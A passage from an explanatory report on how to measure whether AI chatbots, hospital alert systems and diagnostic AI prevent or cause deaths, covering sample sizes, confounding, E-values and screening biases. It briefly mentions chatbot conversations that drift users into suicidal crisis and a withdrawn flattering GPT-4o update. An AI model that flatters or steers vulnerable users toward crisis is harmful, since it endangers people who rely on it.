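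Researchers also have to decide how long after a conversation a user still counts as exposed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If researchers treated only the day of a conversation as exposed, they would count a suicide attempt two weeks later as unexposed and could miss the harm.

Suicide deaths are also harder to study than attempts, because the basic method assumes that the outcome doesn't change later exposure, and a person who dies stops using chatbots. Researchers can adapt the method or look only at the period before the death.

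### Linking usage logs to death records

A more direct design would link a company's usage logs to a national death register. An independent body could do the matching, so that the company never learned who had died and the researchers never saw names or conversations. The researchers could then compare people of the same age, sex and earlier mental health who differed in how much they used the chatbot, or in which product or version they used.

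A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a risk ratio RR at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a study with two groups of equal size needs about 31.4 / (ln RR)² deaths in total, where ln is the natural logarithm. At the American suicide rate, the study would need the following numbers.

| Increase in suicide rate | Deaths needed | People followed for one year |
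|---|---|---|
| 50% | 190 | 1.4 million |
| 20% | 940 | 6.9 million |
| 10% | 3,500 | 25 million |
| 1% | 320,000 | 2.3 billion |

ChatGPT has enough users for a study to detect a 10 percent effect. Detecting a 1 percent effect would require about three years of data on suicides among all its users worldwide, even though an effect of that size would mean about 1,080 deaths every year.

A study of people at high risk could be much smaller. If users whom OpenAI's system flags had a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year (an invented figure), about 700,000 of them would be enough to detect a 10 percent difference. OpenAI could avoid confounding by switching on a new safeguard for flagged users in random order over several months and comparing deaths between those who had it and those still waiting. Withholding a safeguard that probably saves lives would be hard to justify, but if the company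 needs months to introduce it anyway, randomizing the order would not lengthen the average wait.

### When the chatbot changes overnight

Past changes to a model can serve as an easier substitute, because users don't choose when the company makes them. If suicides among users fell just after a company added a safeguard, while those among similar non-users stayed level, the safeguard would be a plausible reason.

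Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on 2 September that OpenAI was beginning to route some conversations showing acute distress to models that apply safety rules more consistently. By late October, OpenAI had also released an update that it estimated reduced failing replies about self-harm by 65 percent. Each change could serve as a natural experiment, but they came so close together that researchers could hardly separate their effects using monthly death figures. OpenAI was also adding crisis hotlines and break reminders, so if deaths did fall, researchers might have to attribute the drop to all the changes combined.

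The flattering GPT-4o update has a clearer start and end because OpenAI withdrew it within days, but few deaths occur in so short a time. Even with today's 1.2 billion users, about 1,200 suicides would be expected in four days, and chance alone could move that number by nearly 6 percent either way. Harm that took weeks to develop would appear only after the update had ended.

All these comparisons estimate the effect of one version of a chatbot relative to another. Finding that a safeguard prevented 200 deaths wouldn't show whether people would be safer with no chatbot.

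### What national suicide statistics could detect

Without usage logs, researchers have only national totals. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and, provisionally, 48,789 in 2025. If chance were the only source of variation, a change of about 430 deaths, or 0.9 percent, would be detectable.

Suicide rates also change for many other reasons. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate rose 37 percent between 2000 and 2018, fell 5 percent by 2020, and then climbed to 14.3 per 100,000 in 2022. By 2024 it had fallen to 13.7. The launch of the 988 crisis line in 2022 may have contributed to that fall, according to KFF, as may greater distance from the pandemic.

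These swings suggest that a forecast of next year's total would typically be wrong by about 3 percent. An effect would then have to reach about 6 percent, or 2,900 deaths a year, to be distinguishable from forecast error, and about 8 percent for researchers to detect it reliably. If half of the people who would otherwise die by suicide use chatbots, a 6 percent national change requires a 12 percent change among users. Chatbots could therefore be causing or preventing a net 1,000 American suicides a year, and the national total would not reveal it.

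The total can still provide evidence against very large effects. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of chatbot use imply that the average number of weekly users in the United States rose by about 100 million between 2024 and 2025. At the general suicide rate, about 13,700 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year. If using a chatbot raised the risk by 20 percent, the additional users would have added about 2,700 deaths, but the provisional total fell by 35. Something else could have offset that increase, and the 2025 count may still rise, so this is only moderate evidence against a 20 percent effect.

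Separate figures for teenagers would help, because a harm confined to them would be too small to notice in the national total. About 1,500 of the roughly 26 million Americans aged 12 to 17 die by suicide each year, a rate of 5.7 per 100,000. A 10 percent increase would add 150 deaths, which is 0.3 percent of all American suicides but twice the variation that chance would usually produce in the teenage figure.

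Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, so they give researchers more data, but attempt rates measured per emergency visit also depend on how many visits are made for other reasons. Singichetti and colleagues found that visits for suspected suicide attempts among 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Most of that rise of nearly 8 percent came from a 5 percent drop in the age group's emergency visits overall. The average monthly number of visits for suspected attempts rose by only 2 percent, from 3,225 to 3,295. Someone looking only at the rates could credit chatbots with the fall or blame them for the full rise.

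## Measuring deaths prevented by hospital warning systems

Hospitals can measure deaths much more directly than chatbot companies can, because they know which patients set off an alert, when the alerts began and who died. At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals, about 20 percent of patients whose condition reached the alert threshold died within 30 days when no alerts were running. With a death rate that high, the sample-size formula used for chatbots shows that about 5,500 such patients would be enough to detect a 16 percent fall in mortality, whereas detecting a similar change in suicide takes millions of users. Most of the doubt about hospital alerts is therefore about how many patients would have died without them.

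### Before and after in San Diego

COMPOSER is a deep-learning program that checks emergency patients' records every hour and estimates their risk of developing sepsis within four hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the risk is high, the nurse who opens the patient's record sees a warning and can message a doctor. Two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

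COMPOSER lowered in-hospital mortality by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 3.5. Among 1,152 patients, that is 22 deaths prevented in about five months. One of the researchers told Barber (2024), in *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis*, that the system saved about 60 lives a year. Scaling the 22 deaths to a full year gives 55, with an interval of about 9 to 101.

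But mortality did not fall by 1.9 points.

| | Mortality | Deaths among 1,152 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before COMPOSER | 10.3% | 119 |
| Predicted without COMPOSER | 11.4% | 131 |
| Actual, with COMPOSER | 9.5% | 109 |

Mortality actually fell by 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the reported 1.9, more than half the benefit, come from a statistical model, which used earlier trends, the season and the patients' characteristics to predict that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the 145 days covered the winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. The raw rates would give about 23 lives saved a year instead of 55, and chance alone could easily produce a 0.8-point fall.

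In a before-and-after study, a general improvement in care can also look like an effect of the new system. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 months apart, so if sepsis mortality had already been falling by 0.7 points a year, it would have dropped by 0.8 points without COMPOSER. The statistical model adjusts for a steady trend, but it can't separate COMPOSER's effect from that of another change that began the same winter. Data from a hospital that didn't use COMPOSER could have revealed such a change, but Boussina and colleagues had no comparison hospital because all of the health system's emergency departments started using the program. They say that no other quality-improvement project was under way.

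The mix of patients may have changed too. To count as having sepsis in this study, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts more tests and treatment can add milder cases to the count. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 a day before COMPOSER to 7.9 a day after. Suppose COMPOSER saved nobody but led staff to find 110 extra patients with mild cases, 2 percent of whom died. If the other 1,042 patients died at the old rate of 10.3 percent, 107 of them would die, along with 2 of the mild cases, for a total of 109 deaths, the same as the actual number.

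The researchers told Barber that coding and screening practices had not changed and that they had seen no significant increase in cases or change in case mix. Winter may account for the extra patients. Counting deaths among all emergency patients would avoid the problem, but the effect would be harder to detect because most of them don't have sepsis.

The improvement in treatment also looks small next to the claimed fall in deaths. About 53 percent of patients received the full recommended package of tests, fluids and antibiotics, compared with a predicted 48 percent. For every 100 patients, 5 more received the package and a claimed 1.9 fewer died. If COMPOSER saved lives only in this way, the package would have had to save 38 percent of those extra patients, when only 11 percent of all patients were expected to die. Faster antibiotics could have helped other patients as well, but a fall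 of 1.9 percentage points is probably too high.

### Comparing fast and slow responses

A study at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins examined another sepsis program, TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises the result for 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent (interval 9.4 to 27.0 percent).

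Like the DeepCARS study, this study compares patients by how staff responded, so it doesn't show how many would have died without the program. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) nonetheless describes it as a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality.

The fast responses were also not assigned at random. A nurse may recognise sepsis at once in a feverish patient with low blood pressure. The same nurse may hesitate over a patient with advanced cancer and vague symptoms, who is more likely to die however quickly the nurse responds. Staff on an overloaded ward may both respond slowly and give worse care. These differences could exaggerate the benefit of a fast response, but if staff hurry to the sickest patients, the bias could hide a benefit instead. Park and colleagues reported 35 percent lower mortality with DeepCARS after adjustment, but the interval ran from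 2 to 68 percent.

The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose that some unrecorded factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of death by *b*. It can create a false risk ratio of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* and *b* both equal to E, and the false risk ratio equal to the observed one, gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR. The solution is:

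E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. A reduction of 18.7 percent is a risk ratio of 0.813, which becomes 1.23:

1.23 + √(1.23 × 0.23) = 1.76

A hidden factor could explain the TREWS result if it were 1.76 times as common among patients with slow responses and multiplied the risk of death by 1.76. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. This threshold of 1.76, called the E-value, falls to 1.44 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, a 9.4 percent reduction in mortality.

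These are minimum strengths, and a realistic factor usually has to be stronger. For example, if 40 percent of the slow group and 20 percent of the fast group had some serious illness, that illness would have to multiply the risk of death by 2.5 to explain the result. Advanced cancer could raise the risk that much, but the study's adjustments may already have removed much of its influence. The E-value can't show whether such a hidden factor exists, and it doesn't cover other errors such as immortal time bias.

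### Hospitals that start at different times

A better comparison uses hospitals that don't yet have the system to estimate what would have happened without it. In an invented example, some hospitals switch on an alert program while others wait.

| Mortality among patients who reach the threshold | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that switched the program on | 24% | 18% | −6 points |
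| Hospitals still waiting | 16% | 14% | −2 points |

In a before-and-after study, the program would appear to prevent 6 deaths per 100 patients. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the fall of 2 deaths per 100 at the waiting hospitals, which leaves 4. This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that mortality at the first hospitals would also have fallen by 2 per 100 without the program.

Nobody can observe that trend. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but the first hospitals might still have hired more night nurses in the month the program began. Researchers also have to decide whether "parallel" means an equal fall in percentage points or an equal proportional fall. Mortality at the waiting hospitals fell by an eighth. The same proportional fall at the other hospitals would have taken them from 24 to 21 percent, which means the program prevented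 3 deaths per 100 patients, not 4.

Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019, after a pilot at two others. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) used each hospital as a comparison until it started the program. Because the hospitals started on different dates, a single event such as a bad flu season is less likely to look like an effect of the program. The researchers recalculated every patient's hourly score from stored records and compared everyone who reached the alert threshold, whether or not staff responded.

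Mortality within 30 days was 15.8 percent with the program and 20.4 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, a shared time trend and patients' characteristics, the risk ratio was 0.84, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.90. The E-value is 1.67, slightly lower than for TREWS, but it depends only on the size of the effect. This is still the better study, because a hidden factor could explain the result only if it changed at each hospital around the time the program started.

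Such a factor is possible because most hospitals did not start the program in random order. The three hospitals where researchers expected the most deaths and other bad outcomes went first, in random order, and the other 16 followed in an order based on practicality and geography. By mid-January 2019 every hospital had the program, so estimates for the last weeks depend on the assumed time trend.

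The researchers also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. The longest follow-up they report suggests that they stopped tracking patients when the study ended in February 2019. If so, they missed some deaths among patients with alerts in the last month, all of whom were in the program group. Missing a third of the deaths after roughly 1,000 alerts would account for about a tenth of the estimated benefit.

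The estimate of 520 lives saved a year (confidence interval 209 to 831) is also a projection. It assumes that all the hospitals use the program for the whole year, but most of them had no alerts for much of the study. In the program group, a reduction in mortality of 3.8 percentage points across 15,487 hospital stays implies about 590 deaths prevented in two and a half years.

The figure of 520 deaths prevented a year looks somewhat high, even as a projection. Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible hospital stays. There were about 153,000 such stays a year, which gives about 460 deaths prevented. A total of 520 would require about 173,000 stays. That is close to the yearly total if it includes patients admitted straight to intensive care, but the study excluded those patients from the eligible group.

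### Patients who never set off an alert

A *negative control* is an outcome or a group of people that the system should not affect. If it changes anyway, something else was probably happening at the same time.

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and colleagues in which a warning program ran for ten months without alerting staff. After a two-month introduction, it ran for another ten months with alerts. Mortality fell significantly among the patients it flagged, but it also fell among patients it never flagged. Staff training, or extra attention to all patients during the project, could explain both falls. Of the five research groups in the review that reported hospital mortality, only Winslow's found a significant reduction.

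Kaiser Permanente's program did better on this check. Among 504,889 hospital stays without an alert, the risk ratio for death was 0.97, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.02. If that 3 percent reflects a general improvement that also helped the flagged patients, the risk ratio for the program itself is 0.84/0.97, or 0.87, which is a reduction of 13 percent instead of 16. However, intensive care admissions fell by 9 percent among patients with alerts and by 6 percent among those without, so much of that fall may have had other causes.

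Patients without alerts are an imperfect negative control, because alerts for other patients could harm them by drawing nurses away. Escobar and colleagues included them to look for such harm. A general improvement could have hidden it, since the two would move the risk ratio in opposite directions.

### A randomised trial in Taiwan

Random assignment makes the groups similar even in ways that nobody recorded. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 doctors. An AI program read their electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and estimated each patient's risk of death. Doctors received a report for patients in the alert group, with a warning if the risk was higher than that of 95 percent of a reference population. About one in ten hospital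 patients was above this level.

| Within 90 days | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share who died | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Deaths per 1,000 patients | 36 | 43 |
| Approximate deaths, if the groups were equal in size | 287 | 343 |

The alerts prevented 7 deaths per 1,000 patients, or one for every 143. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (interval 0.70 to 0.99), meaning that patients in the alert group died at a 17 percent lower rate. The trial is good evidence that the alerts saved some lives, but it doesn't establish how many, because applying the interval to the 43 deaths per 1,000 gives a range from 13 deaths prevented to fewer than one.

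The relative effect in Taiwan is almost the same as Kaiser Permanente's 16 percent. The absolute figures look very different because Kaiser Permanente's figure of about 38 deaths prevented per 1,000 covers only patients who reached its program's threshold, while Taiwan's 7 per 1,000 covers everyone in the trial, most of whom were at low risk. Kaiser Permanente's equivalent figure for all eligible stays is 3.0 per 1,000.

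The benefit in Taiwan was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. Among these patients, 0.2 percent died of heart disease with alerts and 2.4 percent without. If each arm of the trial had about 800 of them, about 2 died of heart disease with alerts and 19 without, a surprisingly large effect based on few deaths. That difference would account for only 17 of the roughly 56 fewer deaths in the whole trial. The rest of the reduction must have been in deaths from other causes, which is possible because the program predicted death from any cause. All-cause mortality is the safer result to rely on, since nobody has to judge why a patient died.

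Lin, Liu and colleagues disclose that many of them may profit from sales of the program outside Taiwan's military hospitals, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the trial. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

### Randomising whole hospitals

The same doctors may treat patients with and without alerts, as they could in the Taiwan trial. If the alerts made them more watchful with everyone, the trial would underestimate the benefit. A *cluster-randomised* trial avoids much of this bias by assigning whole wards or hospitals to use alerts or not, and can also count any harm to patients without alerts.

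Randomising hospitals instead of individual patients requires a larger trial, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes and so each additional patient adds less information. The trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* times as many patients, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. If 20 hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients and *ρ* is 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the 20,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,800 individually randomised ones.

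A *stepped-wedge* trial is a cluster-randomised trial in which every hospital eventually gets the system, as at Kaiser Permanente, but at a randomly chosen time. It partly offsets the loss of information by comparing each hospital's results before and after it gets the system. The forthcoming Korean trial of cardiac-arrest alerts has this design, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a protocol published in October 2026. Some of the protocol's authors work for VUNO, a Korean medical AI company.

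Trials that don't count deaths can still show whether alerts speed up care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand in which 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with AI alerts, compared with about 60 percent without them. In a Taiwanese trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025), using AI to spot heart attacks on ECGs cut the median time from arrival to the opening of the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes. Faster treatment probably saves some lives, but estimating how many requires further evidence. The same problem arises with AI cancer screening.

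### The model, the alert or the nurses

Even a perfect trial of Kaiser Permanente's program would measure the combined effect of its algorithm and the care organized around it. The alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, who checked the patient's record and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. At hospitals where the program was active, the rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. Kaiser Permanente credits staff collaboration and changes in working practices as well as the software.

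An invented example shows how the effect could be divided.

| Care for patients who reach the threshold | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ward care | 200 |
| Response nurses guided by a conventional warning score | 175 |
| Response nurses guided by AI | 168 |

The whole package prevents 32 deaths per 1,000, but replacing the conventional score with AI prevents only 7. Kaiser Permanente's study compares something like the first row with the last. A hospital that bought the software without hiring the nurses would have no reason to expect to prevent 32 deaths per 1,000. The other 25 can't be credited to the nurses alone, because the nurses also relied on a warning.

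Escobar and colleagues could not identify what lowered mortality. They found no clinically significant differences in treatment or in how often staff measured vital signs, but their data may have been too coarse to show what staff did after an alert. They also could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture was responsible. The likely explanation is clearer in Taiwan, where flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care.

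An alert that doesn't change care can't prevent deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a randomised trial of AI that looked for weakly pumping hearts. Doctors usually follow up such a finding with an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1 percent of patients had one with the alerts and 17.3 percent without. The hazard ratio for death was 1.00, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.17. This doesn't contradict the trial by Lin, Liu and colleagues, because this program looked for something different and doctors apparently did little in response to its alerts.

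### False alarms and harm

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial program, detected 33 percent of sepsis cases in an outside test summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If both figures applied to the same hospital, and staff acknowledged correct alerts no more often than false ones, they would acknowledge an alert for only about 4 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Some of those alerts would come too late to help, because the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

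False alarms can also cause harm that a study doesn't count. Earlier research found that about 20 percent of COMPOSER's alerts were correct at the setting used in San Diego, which would mean that about 188 of the 235 alerts a month were false. Some of those patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need, or waited while a nurse dealt with the alert. Boussina and colleagues analysed only patients with sepsis, so the death of a patient without sepsis would not have reduced their count of 22 lives saved.

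The clearest warning comes from simpler alerts for sudden kidney damage. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* describes two randomised trials of these alerts by Wilson and colleagues. One, at a single hospital, found no improvement in mortality. The other, at six hospitals, showed no effect overall, but this hid wide variation between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients died with the alerts and 8.6 percent without. Nobody has fully explained the difference, and it may be partly chance, since the researchers looked at several hospitals separately.

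Hospitals could catch such problems earlier by monitoring a program after it is in use. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes that hospitals track how often AI-assisted care ends in a bad outcome, adjusted for how ill the patients are. To attribute any of the harm to AI, a hospital would still need a valid comparison. It could get one by withholding alerts from a small random sample of patients, if it is truly uncertain whether the alerts help.

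The wider evidence on mortality is mixed. In *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026), 5 of the 12 studies that measured mortality found better survival and 7 found no significant change. Many studies are too small to detect a 16 percent reduction, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that an alert doesn't work. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022) pooled earlier studies of sepsis alerts and found lower mortality overall. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct studies in which a general improvement in care was counted as an effect of the alerts.

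## Judging whether better AI diagnosis saves lives

Studies of hospital alerts can count deaths because many of the patients die within weeks. Deaths are harder to count in screening studies, since most people who have a mammogram don't have breast cancer, and those who do may live for many years whether or not a radiologist spots it that day. Studies of diagnostic AI therefore usually report an earlier outcome, such as the number of cancers found.

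For a better reading to prevent a death, the AI has to help find disease that the usual reading would have missed, and someone has to respond correctly. The patient then has to start treatment earlier, and the treatment has to work better because it is early. In an invented example, 100,000 people have a scan and 800 of them have cancer. The usual reading finds 560 of the cancers, and 160 of the 800 people would die of the disease. With AI, the reading finds 680 of the cancers.

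| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Extra cancers found with AI | 120 |
| Doctors order the right follow-up | 108 |
| Treatment starts at an earlier stage than it otherwise would | 60 |
| Would have died with later treatment | 15 |
| Survive because treatment came earlier | 6 |

AI finds 21 percent more cancers, but deaths fall by less than 4 percent, from 160 to 154. The benefit shrinks most at the third step. The other 48 people either would soon have had symptoms and received much the same treatment, or had cancers that would never have harmed them.

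### Thirteen hours out of 46 days

A British trial shows how an improvement at one step of diagnosis can be lost at later steps. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary-care staff had requested. On randomly chosen days, AI moved suspicious X-rays up the queue for reporting. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34.

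Patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without the faster queue. The 558 people with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with it and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time to treatment and stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. The 13 hours saved were about 1 percent of the 46 days, and most of the waiting happened at other steps. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to a same-day CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

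The AI read X-rays on all days, so the trial tested only the queue and doesn't show whether AI readings help find cancers that radiologists miss. They might, since the AI marked 53 of the 558 patients' X-rays as abnormal when the radiology report called them normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the AI and the report both called the X-ray abnormal.

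In Kenya, the weak point seems to have been the response to the AI's advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors there, to see patients with or without advice from an LLM. Expert reviewers judged that officers with the LLM wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the LLM, but the interval ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

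The experts also reviewed 1,000 consultations in which the LLM had raised its most serious warning. They rated 92 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. Software randomly assigned each woman's images to one of two kinds of reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

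In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

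| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers (confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), with almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the AI-supported method finds more cancers with less work.

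*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not find but that are diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancer rate, the trial's main outcome, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000. For 53,000 women, that means 11 fewer interval cancers, with a range from 37 fewer to 15 more.

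MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to check that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided that the AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. It passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 18 percent. The trial didn't establish any reduction, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

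The increase in sensitivity can also mislead. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) with AI. If there had been 93 interval cancers with AI, the same as without it, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent. So about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on a drop in interval cancers.

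### Why MASAI gives no number of lives saved

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group, although randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with the disease. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 28. The next round of screening would probably have found some of the 65, and others might never have caused symptoms.

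Suppose that finding a cancer at screening instead of later lowers a woman's risk of dying from it by 10 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. AI would then prevent about one death among 53,000 women if only the 11 women benefit, and about eight if all 76 do. The trial can't show which of these women benefit. Allowing for chance would widen the range to include no benefit or some harm.

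Nobody has yet compared deaths between the two groups, and with two years of follow-up there would be few to compare. The result also depends on what AI is compared with. In many places one radiologist reads each mammogram, so adding AI there could have a different effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study with single reading, in which AI support raised detection by 14 percent. In another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by only 4 percent, which could be due to chance.

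The reduced workload might itself prevent deaths. If a region has too few radiologists, 48,000 fewer readings could let it screen women who would otherwise wait, as long as it doesn't cut staff instead.

### Longer survival with the same number of deaths

Hospitals and companies often report five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Better detection can raise this figure without preventing any deaths.

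Five-year survival rates can rise without anyone living longer, and one reason is *lead-time bias*. Suppose a woman's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill her at 70. If a scan finds it at 63 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70. She now counts as a five-year survivor only because her cancer was found four years earlier.

*Length bias* arises because slow-growing tumours stay detectable by a scan for longer before they cause symptoms. Suppose 100 slow and 100 fast tumours become detectable each year, and the slow ones then take four years to cause symptoms while the fast ones take one. A scan of everyone on a single day could find 400 slow tumours and 100 fast ones. If slow tumours kill 10 percent of patients and fast ones kill 50 percent, then even if the scan helps nobody, 18 percent of the patients it finds will die, compared with 30 percent of all patients.

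*Overdiagnosis* is the extreme case, in which screening finds a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. This invented example combines overdiagnosis with lead time for two equal groups of 100,000 people.

| | Usual reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cancers diagnosed | 400 | 400 |
| Harmless cancers diagnosed | 0 | 100 |
| Deaths within five years of diagnosis | 100 | 70 |
| Later deaths from these cancers | 0 | 30 |
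| Five-year survival | 75% | 86% |
| Total deaths from cancer | 100 | 100 |

Suppose 75 percent of 400 cancer patients survive five years after diagnosis. Diagnosing another 100 people with harmless cancers raises the survival rate to 80 percent. If earlier diagnosis then moves 30 deaths past the five-year mark, the rate rises to 86 percent, though no one lives longer. Comparing deaths among everyone assigned to each group in a trial avoids these errors, because the number of people in a group doesn't depend on who gets a diagnosis or when.

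The amount of overdiagnosis that AI adds is uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an estimate that 3.7 percent of the cancers found by ordinary British screening are overdiagnosed. The share may well be higher among the extra cancers that only AI-supported reading catches, since these are not a random sample.

In MASAI, 23 of the 76 extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. None of these 23 was low-grade ductal cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. The other 53 were invasive, and most were small. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes these small invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but 33 of the 53 were grade I, the least aggressive-looking grade, as length bias would predict. However,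 screening with AI found 16 cancers of the dangerous triple-negative type, compared with 6 without it.

### When an earlier measure is good enough

A *surrogate outcome* is an earlier measure that stands in for the one people care about. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted death. A randomised trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. So even a measure that predicts death well may not show whether a treatment prevents it.

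Colonoscopy raises a milder version of this problem. Doctors use a flexible camera to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Patients are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer if their doctor has a higher adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds adenomas. AI also raises this rate in many trials. But doctors with higher rates may also be more thorough in other ways, and the extra growths found with AI are mostly tiny and less likely to become dangerous. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people and found that AI significantly raised the detection rate only among those with a positive stool test. The increase came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent check-ups.

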